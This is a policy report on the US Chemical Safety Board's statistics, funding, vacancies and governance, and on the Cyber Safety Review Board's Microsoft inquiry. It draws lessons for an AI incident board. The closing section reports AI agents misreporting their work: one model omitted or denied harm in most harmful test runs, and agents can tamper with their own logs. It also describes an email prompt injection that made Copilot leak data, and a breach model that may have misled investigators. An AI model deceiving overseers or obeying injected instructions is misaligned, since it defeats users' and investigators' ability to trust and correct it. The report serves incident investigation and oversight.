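In June 2026 PEER, which had sued the CSB over accident reporting, pointed to a rise in the reports companies had filed. PEER's *Industrial Chemical Accidents Rise Amid Safety Rollbacks* (2026) counted 131 accidental releases in 2025, two fewer than PCI found in the database in July. PCI could not establish why the counts differed, but the CSB revises the data every quarter and adds late reports.

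Other counts measure different things. Coming Clean's *Serious Chemical Accidents Are Rising in the U.S* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of deaths in the CSB's data. Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* reports that the EPA counts accidents at the roughly 12,000 sites covered by its prevention programme.

| Measure | Period | Change |
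|---|---|---|
| Serious releases reported to the CSB (PCI) | 2021 to 2025 | From 83 to 133, up 60% |
| Releases with a death or serious injury (PCI) | 2021 to 2025 | From 60 to 91, up 52% |
| Deaths in reported releases (Coming Clean) | 2024 to 2025 | Almost doubled, to 48 |
| Accidents under the EPA's programme (Inside Climate News) | 2014 to 2023 | A significant fall, according to the EPA |

The first two rows may partly reflect better reporting. The reporting rule was less than a year old at the start of 2021, and some companies probably did not know about it. The EPA's first penalty for failing to report came in July 2025, which gave companies a new reason to comply during the last year of the count. Inflation may also have added some cases, because the same fire costs more to repair each year and is more likely to reach the $1 million reporting threshold.

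However, inflation cannot explain most of the rise, because 31 of the 50 additional releases in 2025 involved a death or serious injury, and those count whatever the property damage. Deaths are also harder to overlook than damaged equipment. The figures give some reason to think that accidents really became more common, or at least more harmful.

Annual death tolls are an unreliable guide because a single disaster can change them so much. The tank failure at Longview killed 11 people, almost a quarter of the total for all of 2025. Different measures can also rise by very different amounts. In the year to September 2023, reported incidents rose by 51 percent and fatal accidents by 78 percent, but accidents with serious injuries rose by only 11 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rise in Chemical Accidents Should Augment Safety Board Response*.

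The CSB's database also leaves out many events. The New Lede's *As chemical accidents surge, watchdog warns of looming safety rollbacks* (2026) cites a much larger count from the non-profit Coming Clean of at least 1,463 hazardous incidents since January 2021, or about five a week. A coalition tracks these incidents through news reports and includes those that led only to an evacuation or an order to stay indoors. This count has its own bias because it depends on what local journalists cover.

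The decline in the EPA's figures and the increase in the CSB's could both be real. The two sets of figures overlap for only three years, and many of the releases reported to the CSB may have happened at sites outside the EPA's programme. The database does not identify which sites the programme covers. The EPA argues that the decline shows companies were preventing accidents successfully before it tightened the rule in 2024. Jeff Ruch of PEER replies that the previous administration drew the opposite conclusion from the same data, and that the EPA cannot show that companies' prevention plans caused any decline.

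### Could anyone measure the CSB's effect?

Ruch's objection applies equally to anyone who credits the CSB with a fall in accidents or blames it for a rise. None of these counts is designed to isolate the board's influence. In its release, PEER calls the CSB highly influential and puts the adoption rate of its recommendations at almost 90 percent. That figure is close to the CSB's closure rate, which includes recommendations that recipients refused. Even an accurate adoption rate would not show how many accidents recipients avoided.

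The counts also lack a denominator. If chemical plants produced more in 2025 than in 2021, or if more of them were operating, the number of accidents could rise while the risk at each plant stayed the same. PEER blames ageing equipment, noting that most American refineries date from before 1985. Older equipment could cause more accidents even if every CSB recommendation worked. API's Recommended Practice 754 avoids part of this problem because it divides the number of releases by the hours worked. An AI incident board would need a similar denominator from the start, such as the number of tasks AI agents perform, or it could mistake wider use of AI for worse safety.

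The lack of a comparison group is harder to fix. The CSB publishes its reports for everyone, so every American refinery had the chance to learn from Texas City. Comparing a plant before and after its own disaster would overstate the CSB's effect, because major accidents are rare at any one site and most plants that have just had one would go several years without another even if they ignored every recommendation.

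California offers a better opportunity because its 2017 rules apply only to refineries in that state, so a researcher could compare the change there with the change in states such as Texas and Louisiana over the same years. California has too few refineries for a useful count of disasters, but smaller leaks are common enough to analyse if companies record them consistently. The study would measure the effect of the rules, but the researcher would still have to decide how much of the rules to credit to the CSB.

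A study should also measure how much harm each accident does, because some safety measures can save lives without reducing the number of accidents. Moving trailers away from a refinery unit protects the people in them if the unit explodes, and a valve that workers can close from a distance limits a leak after it starts. The CSB's database would reflect part of that benefit if a fire stayed small enough to injure nobody and do less than $1 million in damage, because the company would not have to report it. A fire that still crossed either threshold would add one to the annual total, just as a catastrophe would.

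## Why is the board so often close to closure, and what does that do to its work?

Donald Trump has proposed abolishing the CSB in all six budgets he has sent to Congress since 2017, and Congress has kept the agency open each time. But he can leave board seats empty without Congress's agreement, and the vacancies have become the greater danger. The terms of the two remaining members end in February 2027, and without members the CSB could not approve a report or issue a recommendation. Poor management also did serious damage to the agency in the years before the first abolition proposal.

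### Six proposals and no closure

In March 2017 the White House proposed to stop funding the CSB from 1 October, the start of the next fiscal year. That July, a House bill included $11 million for the agency, the same as the year before. *House Bill Would Fully Fund U.S. Chemical Safety Board* (Collette, 2017) described relief among labour and safety advocates and among the industries that the CSB often criticises, many of which had found the proposal baffling. The White House proposed ending the funding again in each remaining year of Trump's first term, and in 2025 and 2026.

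The CSB's budget has grown slightly less than prices since the first attempt to close it. It was $14.4 million in fiscal 2025 and $14 million in 2026. Closing the board would save very little. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026), the bill that funds the CSB and about three dozen other bodies came to $42.6 billion for 2026, and the CSB's share was about 0.03 percent.

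A deep cut has been a more realistic threat than closure. In July 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 33–28 for a bill that included about $8.2 million for the CSB (Safety+Health, *House committee approves bill with Chemical Safety Board funding*). Two days later the Senate committee voted 26–2 for a bill that included $14.4 million (Safety+Health, *Senate committee advances bill that would preserve Chemical Safety Board funding*). Both votes were on whole bills, so they don't measure support for the CSB. Chemical Facility Security News (2025) saw no particular hostility to the board in the House figure, since neither committee's report criticised it and the House was trying to cut spending generally.

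| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| White House request | $0 | $0 |
| First House figure | $8.2 million | About $8 million |
| House committee's final figure | $8.2 million | $14 million |
| Outcome | $14 million, enacted in January 2026 | Temporary funding until 11 December 2026 |

If a cut of that size fell evenly on staff, the CSB would keep about 25 of its 42 professionals. Congress avoided the cut for 2026, but didn't settle the CSB's funding until almost four months into the fiscal year. In the meantime, the government shut down for 43 days, according to TribLive, and the CSB then ran on a temporary funding extension due to expire on 30 January.

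For 2027, a House subcommittee returned to the lower figure. In May 2026 it approved a bill that would have cut the CSB's budget by more than 41 percent, according to Safety+Health's *‘What does improve safety is people,’ Chemical Safety Board member says*. The tank at Longview failed after that vote, and eight days later the Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment to restore the full $14 million. The amendment came from Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat who sits on the committee and represents the town in Congress, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026). Dake (2026), in *Longview implosion prompts Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez to fight for chemical safety board’s funding*, reports that members of both parties supported it.

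The rescue was partly luck, because the disaster happened a week before the committee met, in the district of one of its members. The Senate might have reversed the cut anyway, as it had the year before, but an agency that investigates rare disasters should not depend on their timing to keep its staff.

In early December 2026 the CSB still has no full-year budget. Congress has extended funding at the 2026 rate until 11 December, which gives the CSB roughly $2.8 million for ten weeks. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own version of the full-year bill on 12 November. Trapnell (2026) reports that another extension is the most likely next step. The White House has reportedly suggested extending funding until 31 March, while some Democrats prefer a date in February.

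Short funding extensions make planning difficult even when the annual rate stays the same. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Division A—Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) told agencies to take "only the most limited funding action" needed to continue their work. An investigation like the one at Texas City takes two years and can span three fiscal years. The CSB has to hire engineers and commission laboratory tests without knowing whether it can pay for the later stages.

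The CSB has survived largely because Congress created it by statute. A President who wants to abolish it has to persuade both chambers to change the law or withhold its funding. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major computer security failures, operated under an executive order, so the President could end it without asking Congress. An AI incident board would be much safer from closure if Congress created it by statute.

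### Does it duplicate the regulators?

The administration has two arguments for closing the CSB. Sherwood (2026), in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, quotes a White House budget office spokesperson who called the board "redundant" because it duplicates powers that belong to the EPA and OSHA. The budget proposal for 2026 had also argued that the CSB recommends policies it has no authority to create or enforce, and that the work belongs in agencies that can write rules. The Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027*, which the CSB had to publish because it is an executive agency, requests a budget of zero and gives only a general reason, to "streamline functions across government".

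The argument that the CSB duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA has some basis. Both regulators already send people to serious chemical accidents, so a company may have to deal with three federal teams asking for the same records. In the mid-1990s, before Congress funded the CSB, the two regulators also investigated the causes of some accidents together. Their joint report on the 1995 explosion that killed five workers at the Napp Technologies plant in Lodi, New Jersey, covered causes as well as violations. CSB staff overstate their case when they reply that theirs is the only federal agency that investigates chemical disasters, but it is the only one whose main job is to explain them.

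John Bresland, a former chair of the CSB, makes a more careful reply in an opinion piece quoted by Dake. He argues that the regulators concentrate on environmental problems or breaches of workplace standards, while the CSB looks for root causes and publishes the lessons for everyone. The agencies' different timetables support this. OSHA must issue any citation within six months of the violation, so its inspectors have a strong reason to finish quickly. Six months after the Texas City explosion, the CSB had not yet presented even its preliminary findings.

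Moving the work to the regulators would also make it harder for investigators to criticise OSHA and the EPA. The government could give a unit inside OSHA some independence, but the more independence it had, the more it would resemble the CSB.

The rest of the White House's 2027 budget request further weakens the case for a merger. It would cut the EPA's funding by 52 percent, from $8.8 billion to $4.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Much of the EPA's budget goes to grants for states and tribes, so the cut would not fall only on staff. But a plan to transfer the CSB's work would normally include people and money to do it, and neither appears in the CSB's one-page request.

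The White House wants to close the board, but the chemical companies it investigates have defended it. According to Construction Reporter's *Future of Chemical Safety Board Appears Uncertain Heading into 2026* (2025), many members of Congress supported further funding after the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, and the National Society of Professional Engineers prompted them to by opposing the closure. TribLive also lists unions among the board's supporters.

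Companies have good reasons to want the CSB's technical findings, since an explosion at one firm can reveal a hazard at all its competitors. They may also like an investigator that cannot fine them. But an agency that needs the industry's support to survive each budget may hesitate to ask for rules the industry opposes. PEER found that regulatory recommendations fell after 2015, which would fit that explanation, though the fall seems to have started before the first proposal to abolish the board. An AI incident board might come to rely on AI developers in the same way.

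### Is its independence unconstitutional?

The administration also argues that the CSB is "an unconstitutional independent agency" that violates the President's right to oversee the executive branch. The law that created the board lets the President remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. The Constitution gives the executive power to the President, who answers to voters. In the administration's view, if the President cannot freely dismiss officials who use that power, they answer to no one the public elected. The CSB does use government power, since it can issue subpoenas and enter private property.

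Defenders of the board can reply that it has much less power than most independent agencies, because it cannot write rules or punish anyone. Even if the administration is right, its objection is to the protection from dismissal, not to having an investigator. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that Congress could not protect the bureau's single director from dismissal. The court struck out that protection and left the bureau in operation. Congress could do the same for the CSB by removing the protection and keeping the board.

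The drawback of the change is that a President who could dismiss members at will could remove them for a report that embarrassed a regulator or a politically useful company. Members might then soften their findings without anyone asking them to. Congress would have to weigh that risk when it designed an AI incident board, particularly if the government itself used the AI systems under investigation.

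### What happens when the seats are empty?

The CSB last had all five members in 2011. Catherine Sandoval left in July 2025 to return to teaching law, and the two remaining members are Steve Owens, who chairs the board, and Sylvia Johnson. President Biden nominated both, and President Trump has not filled the other three seats.

Two members are just enough for the board to do business. The EPA OIG, the CSB's inspector general, explains that a quorum is three members, or all members if fewer than three are in office. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* describes the CSB as lacking a quorum, but the regulation and the board's practice both support the inspector general. Owens and Johnson approved the Clairton report 2–0 in August 2026. Because a tied vote means no action, either of them can block any report or recommendation.

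According to the EPA OIG, a sole remaining member could approve the budget but not investigation reports or safety recommendations. This seems inconsistent with the CSB's own history. Katherine Lemos was the only member from May 2020 until February 2022. In that time, the agency closed the four AL Solutions recommendations, in October 2020, and published a final report with new recommendations, in May 2021, on a toxic gas release at a pumping station in Odessa, Texas, that killed a worker and his wife.

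The quorum regulation, read literally, makes a lone member a quorum of one, and the CSB relied on that reading while Lemos was in charge. The regulation makes no exception for reports, so the limit the inspector general describes probably comes from a later internal rule or a more cautious legal view. Under that limit, a single member today could do less than Lemos did.

There are good reasons for such a limit. A lone member has no fellow members to question their reading of the evidence. On a full board, five members with different technical backgrounds can challenge each other, and a company or a bereaved family can see from the vote whether they agreed. The inspector general also warns that giving one member every board function weakens the separation of duties, the usual safeguard against one official both making a decision and checking it.

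The CSB may soon have no members. Both members' terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness*, and the inspector general expects Johnson's to end first. The final report on Longview is due that spring. Unless the President nominates new members and the Senate confirms them in time, investigators could finish their report on the 11 deaths with nobody to approve it. They could still examine the metal and interview witnesses if Congress kept paying them. But the chairperson decides whether to send a team to a new accident, so the board would need to delegate that decision before its last member left.

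Federal law lets members of the National Transportation Safety Board stay after their terms end until successors take over. The law that created the CSB has no such provision. A similar clause in the founding law of an AI incident board would cost nothing, and would prevent a President from closing the board by not replacing members whose terms end.

Adding members would not settle who should serve. Gluesenkamp Perez wants some of the CSB's seats to go to people with experience in the trades, arguing that conditions in a mill differ from those in a laboratory. The law requires technical and professional qualifications, which leaves room for that.

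### How the backlog grew and shrank

By 2022 the CSB had only about a dozen investigators, and some of its open cases dated from 2016. Long delays made its advice less useful. Companies that handled combustible dust, for example, waited more than six years for a full account of what caused the Didion Milling explosions.

The abolition proposals probably contributed. In 2018 the inspector general warned that they made it harder for the CSB to attract and keep staff. A chemical engineer with a secure job in industry takes a risk by joining an agency that the President wants to close within a year. With only about a dozen investigators, losing even three or four matters a great deal, since each may be the only one who has worked on a particular case. The vacancies on the board added to the strain, because Lemos had to run the agency and decide every case alone.

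The CSB recovered quickly after Owens took over in July 2022, and it had cleared the backlog by December 2023. It never had more than three members during that period, so the recovery evidently did not require a full board. But by then Congress had also raised the budget from $12 million in fiscal 2021 to $14.4 million in 2023, the White House was no longer trying to abolish the agency, and the agency had new leaders. One recovery is not enough to tell which of these changes mattered most.

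So far the renewed threats have not brought the old delays back. The CSB finished the Clairton investigation in just under a year, despite the long shutdown, two abolition proposals and three empty seats. In December 2025 Owens said that the agency had fewer than 50 employees, all "running as fast as [they] can". Staffing could suffer later, as investigators retire or find more secure jobs and the CSB struggles to replace them. One quick report is also weak evidence about the whole caseload, and the CSB had still not published its full report on the Deer Park refinery after 16 months.

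### Trouble of its own making

The CSB was already slow and divided before the White House proposed to abolish it. In 2013 the inspector general found that it lacked an effective system for completing investigations on time. That September the inspector general took the unusual step of reporting to Congress that the CSB was refusing to hand over documents. Auditors wanted to know whether the CSB's leaders had improperly learned the names of employees who had complained about them to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that protects whistleblowers.

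The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on the CSB in June 2014. A report by the committee's Republican staff accused Rafael Moure-Eraso, then the CSB's chair, and other senior officials of creating a hostile workplace that drove out experienced investigators and delayed their cases. Beth Rosenberg, who had resigned from the board the month before, testified that the agency's leaders treated disagreement as disloyalty. Moure-Eraso blamed the delays largely on a shortage of investigators. This was partly true, since the CSB was investigating the Deepwater Horizon disaster and the Richmond refinery fire with a budget of about $11 million. But the shortage did not justify withholding records from the inspector general, and driving investigators away would have worsened it.

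In January 2015 the board voted 2–1 to cancel many of its governance rules and give the chair, Rafael Moure-Eraso, more control. In the same vote it ended three investigations of accidents from 2009 and 2010 without publishing final reports. Members of both parties in Congress called for Moure-Eraso to resign, and he did so that March after the White House asked him to.

The episode also shows that rules keeping regulators and politicians from directing an investigator do not ensure that it treats its staff fairly or finishes its work. The CSB's problems came into the open only because an inspector general had access to the agency's records and a congressional committee was willing to question its leaders. An AI incident board would need the same kind of scrutiny, from bodies that cannot change its findings.

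The CSB's weak information security would be a more serious problem in an AI investigator. In June 2025 the inspector general rated it at level 2 on a five-level scale, meaning the agency has written policies but does not apply them consistently. The White House budget office considers level 4 effective. The CSB has also had no chief information officer since that month. A chemical company may worry about its trade secrets, but an AI developer would be handing over activity logs and perhaps access to a model that criminals or foreign governments would like to steal. It could reasonably object to giving these to an agency that could not keep them safe.

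## What did a similar board for software achieve?

The US Cyber Safety Review Board (the cyber board) was the closest thing to a trial of a no-blame investigator for software. Between 2022 and January 2025, it completed three reports on computer security failures. The third led to visible changes at Microsoft, but the government dismissed the board's members while they were working on a fourth inquiry.

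### A board with no law of its own

In 2020 Russian hackers broke into at least nine federal agencies and more than 100 companies, partly through flaws in software made by the American firm SolarWinds. In response, President Biden created the cyber board by executive order in May 2021, and its first members joined in February 2022. The board was modeled on the NTSB, but a president cannot give an agency subpoena power or funding without Congress. The board also had no full-time staff, according to the non-profit newsroom ProPublica.

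| | CSB | Cyber board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order |
| Members | Five seats, confirmed by the Senate | 15 unpaid volunteers, eight from government and seven from the private sector |
| Who chose its cases | The CSB itself | The President, the Homeland Security secretary or the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA |
| How it got evidence | Subpoenas if necessary | Voluntary cooperation |

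### The first two reports

The executive order required the board to start with SolarWinds, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which housed the board, assigned it Log4j instead, a newly discovered flaw in free software that ran on millions of computers. In July 2022 the board reported that it had found no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw, and made 19 recommendations to companies, government bodies and software developers. Its second report, in 2023, covered Lapsus$, a criminal group that extorted well-known companies and government agencies. Robert Silvers, the DHS official who chaired the board, said the two reports had led to important government changes, including new federal rules on cellphones.

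Outside experts were less impressed. Three of them testified at a hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, published as *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, said that if the board had studied a plane crash, it might have found that the pilot flew into the ground and advised against doing so again. John Miller, whose trade association represents 80 technology companies, said the Lapsus$ report seemed to repeat other people's advice. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, wanted the board to study specific failures instead of hacking groups, which other organisations already tracked.

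### How hackers read the government's email

The Cyber Safety Review Board's third report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), did examine a specific failure. It reconstructs how hackers linked to China got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts in May and June 2023. Their targets included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

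When someone signs in to Microsoft's email service, its servers issue a token that proves who the user is and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the key can forge tokens. The hackers had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in how the email service checked tokens, those forged with this key also worked for corporate and government mailboxes, which gave the hackers access to almost any account on the service.

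The State Department noticed the intrusion in mid-June 2023, before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert based on a detailed log of who had opened each mailbox. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a premium licence, and few if any of the other victims had one.

The board's review took about seven months and involved twelve members. Twenty organisations voluntarily gave briefings or written answers, including Microsoft, some of the victims, the FBI, and rival cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Oracle. Many statements in the report have footnotes containing only the word "Anonymized", so readers cannot trace the evidence behind them.

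The board's reasoning resembles the CSB's logic trees. Microsoft had replaced its consumer signing keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had not finished automating the work and had no alert to warn staff that a key was old. The board concluded that the stolen key would not have worked in 2023 without these lapses. The hackers also needed the flaw in the checking of passes to reach any government department's mail.

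### The finding on culture

The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". It gave seven reasons, including the avoidable errors, the failure to detect the theft, and a compromised laptop that Microsoft had let onto its network after buying another company. Some were weaker than others. One was a separate Russian intrusion that the board had not investigated. Another was the importance of Microsoft's products, which is a reason to expect better security but not evidence that the culture was poor.

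The best evidence for the finding is the comparison with other cloud companies, which had security controls that Microsoft lacked. At least one major provider already used each of the main technical safeguards the board recommended, so Microsoft could hardly call them impractical. The CSB had no such comparison when it blamed BP's management for the Texas City explosion. However, the software board cites only its meetings with Google, Amazon and Oracle for its descriptions of their systems, so the comparison relies partly on what Microsoft's competitors said about themselves.

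### The question the board could not answer

The board never learned how the hackers got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, but still did not know the answer nine months after the discovery.

Microsoft had told the public otherwise in a September 2023 blog post. Its most probable explanation was that a file recording a 2021 program crash had accidentally included the key, and that staff had then moved the file to a less protected network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account. Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash file containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. For six months, customers had reason to believe that Microsoft knew the cause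 and had dealt with it.

The correction is the clearest example of what the board achieved simply by asking, but it also shows the limits of asking. When the board pressed Microsoft on whether it would update the post, the company replied that explaining its deliberations would disclose privileged legal advice. Even a subpoena might not have overcome that claim of privilege.

A subpoena would not have explained the theft either, because Microsoft lacked the logs to show how or when the key was taken. The CSB's report on the explosion in West, Texas, had a similar gap, but the gap matters more in the Microsoft case. As the board pointed out, a company that does not know how intruders got in cannot be sure it has shut them out, and the hackers may have taken other keys.

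### What Microsoft did next

The report contains 25 recommendations. The board asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms with deadlines, hold senior managers to it, and consider delaying new features in the meantime. It asked all cloud providers to keep records of access to their signing keys for at least two years after a key expires. It also asked CISA to check every year which safeguards the major providers used and to publish the results, including any refusal to answer.

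A regulator would find it hard to order a company to change its culture or postpone new products. Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Senate Hearing* makes a related argument that the NTSB benefits from leaving others to decide whether to act, because it can then recommend complex or expensive changes.

Microsoft accepted the report in full. In *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, his written testimony to Congress, company president Brad Smith (2024) took responsibility for every issue the board had raised. Smith counted 16 recommendations that applied to Microsoft and said the company was acting on all of them. It had added 1,600 security engineers that fiscal year and planned 800 more positions for the next. On 3 May 2024, about a month after the report came out, Microsoft announced that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress on security. The Record's *Microsoft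 president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) reports that Smith also deflected some of the criticism at the hearing.

Microsoft quickly fixed the most specific weakness. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* reports that the company moved its signing keys into secure hardware that replaces them automatically. The wider programme has been slower. In April 2025 Microsoft listed 28 objectives, five of them nearly complete. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are nearly there and 12 with significant progress. Microsoft included the board's recommendations in these objectives and grades its own work, so the figures cannot be compared with the CSB's adoption rate.

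The board did not cause all of these changes. Microsoft launched the security programme in November 2023, months before the report, and expanded it in January 2024 after the Russian intrusion. It had also recently stopped charging extra for detailed logs, a change the board then recommended to the whole industry. The report's main effect was probably to put pressure on senior managers. It led directly to the congressional hearing, and the pay policy closely followed its advice to hold leaders accountable.

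### Competitors, officials and the case they skipped

Smith accepted the findings but said it was a mistake for the board to include competitors of the company under review. He warned that other companies might cooperate less than Microsoft had. The board already required members to step aside if a review covered their employer's products or a competitor's. Three private-sector members did so in the Microsoft case, including the deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google.

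After the recusals, eight of the 12 members who took part were government officials, and officials have conflicts of interest too. The board addressed recommendations to CISA and the White House budget office, each of which had an official on the review. Senator Ron Wyden suspected the board had avoided investigating the SolarWinds attack because an inquiry would have exposed serious government negligence. ProPublica reported that Microsoft had known about a flaw used in that attack and had refused to fix it. Wyden thought proper oversight might have prevented the 2023 intrusion. DHS replied that the two incidents were quite different.

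Silvers defended the choice of Log4j as the more urgent case, and said others had already studied SolarWinds closely. The Government Accountability Office at first found that the board had not carried out the President's instruction. After DHS objected, the office marked the instruction as "fully implemented", based on the Log4j report and a secret White House review that the office had not seen. Apart from footnotes, the Log4j report mentions SolarWinds once. Whatever the reason for skipping SolarWinds, the officials who made that choice came from agencies that a review might have criticized.

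The witnesses at the Senate hearing disagreed about whether the board should have subpoena power. Herr called subpoenas a basic tool for investigating companies that have profits to protect. Miller feared that they would damage CISA's cooperative relationship with industry. Wheeler thought the board needed them but should not have them until it was independent, because its members could use them against business rivals. In 2023 DHS proposed a law to give the board limited subpoena power, its own budget and a full-time staff, but by mid-2024 the bill had no sponsor in Congress. Silvers argued against going further by creating a separate agency, saying it would be expensive and draw scarce experts away from other government work.

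### Dismissed by memo

In late 2024 the board began its fourth review, of the hacking of nine American telecoms companies by a Chinese group called Salt Typhoon. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting Homeland Security secretary dismissed the members of every DHS advisory committee, including the cyber board. The memo, quoted in Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025), gave "eliminating the misuse of resources" as one reason. The cyber board's members were unpaid, so dismissing them cannot have saved much. A former member quoted in *Trump admin fires security board investigating Chinese hack of large ISPs* said the review was "less than halfway" done.

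The next month, a DHS official told senators that the department would restore the board "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted the board's structure reviewed first because he saw no safeguard against conflicts of interest. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the board was still empty in late November 2026.

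That month, Microsoft's email service, the FAA's air traffic network and a classified network at the National Security Agency all failed within six days. Officials and executives said none of the failures was an attack. The board's charter covered serious incidents whether or not a hacker was involved, though it had never reviewed an accidental outage. The organisations have largely been left to investigate their own failures. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) accepts that their explanations may be accurate but argues that an independent body would be easier to believe.

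### Was the problem software or the law?

Most of the board's limits came from its legal form. An act of Congress could have given it money, subpoena power and full-time investigators with no outside employer to protect. It could also have let the board choose its own cases and given its members fixed terms. The board could then have investigated SolarWinds, and a memo could not have stopped the Salt Typhoon review. A statute does not fully protect a board, since the CSB has one and may have no members by March 2027.

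The missing evidence had more to do with the nature of software. An explosion leaves wreckage whether or not the company wants it to, but the theft of a key may leave no trace unless a system was set up to record it. Microsoft could not give some victims logs of the earlier intrusion because it had never collected them. No power given to the board afterwards could have recovered that evidence, but an earlier record-keeping rule might have led Microsoft to collect it.

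Herr noted that the NTSB can address much of its aviation advice to a single regulator, while the cyber board had to persuade many companies and agencies. Log4j was especially difficult because copies of it ran on so many organisations' computers, and each organisation had to fix its own. Microsoft, by contrast, could correct the flaw in its email service for every customer at once, because the service ran on its own servers. An AI incident board would face both situations, because some developers run their models on their own servers and others release copies that anyone can download.

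## Can the root cause of an AI incident be found?

If the right records survive, an investigator can often find the causes of an AI incident that somebody could act on. Software is easy to copy and rerun, so the investigator can recreate the moment before a harmful action hundreds of times, changing one condition to see whether it matters. The CSB cannot do that with a refinery. It is much harder to find out why training left a model inclined to act as it did. But an investigator can look into decisions about testing, staffing and release much as the CSB looked into BP's budgets.

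### Preserving the evidence

The investigator first has to establish exactly which model version was running, what instructions it had and which tools it had permission to use, and to obtain the activity log. The version matters because developers change models without renaming them. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and a test on the earlier version would not have shown why.

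*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the evidence an investigator needs into three kinds. Activity logs record all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including web pages the agent read and the reasoning it wrote out before acting (its chain of thought). System documentation and access include records of how the developer trained the model and what changed in each version and, in serious cases, permission to run the model itself. Tool information covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it and what state it was in before and after the incident. Because logs contain private data and trade secrets, the paper suggests putting a redacted version in the incident report and giving the rest to investigators on request.

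A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows why such evidence is needed. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public account whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The first problem calls for a clearer way to mark who wrote each part of the text the model reads, while the second calls for a model that refuses malicious instructions.

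Logs are easier to share than a broken valve, but they may not last as long. As of 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored. If an incident came to light after two months, investigators might find no log of it.

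*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposes fitting robots with an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that would continuously store what the robot sensed, decided and did. An AI agent already produces most of this information as text, so the equivalent for agents would mainly be a rule about how long to keep it. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping it longer where an incident is more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent can spend a user's money.

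The model itself can also become unavailable. After the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that was mainly responsible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that METR's investigators could not run the model and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Locking up a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevents investigators from rerunning the model to reproduce what happened. An AI incident board would need the power to have a model preserved and to test it in a secure setting. If anyone can download a model, investigators can easily find a copy, but the only log may be on the computer of whoever misused the model.

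### Rebuilding the sequence

The next step is to build a timeline, but first accounts are a poor basis for one. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 public reports of incidents involving AI agents and corrected 76 of their records after checking more detailed sources. According to one headline, an agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

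When an incident involves a single agent, the log usually shows the order of events. The Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents, and METR's three-person team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or fragments of words) long. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They used AI agents for most of the reading. This let them finish in six days on site but also introduced errors, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data. The model that did the reading had taken part in the breach, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents can also tamper with their own records, so the most useful logs are those the agent cannot reach.

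An AI agent's chain of thought gives investigators written reasoning, which chemical plant equipment does not. It may contain a false assumption or an explicit plan to cheat, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the action. An agent's final report can be even less reliable. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm there in 77 of 136 harmful runs. Investigators should look for other evidence to support an agent's account, as they would with a witness statement.

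Guesses about what the model was trying to do call for the same caution. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that one harmful action does not show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. When researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations.

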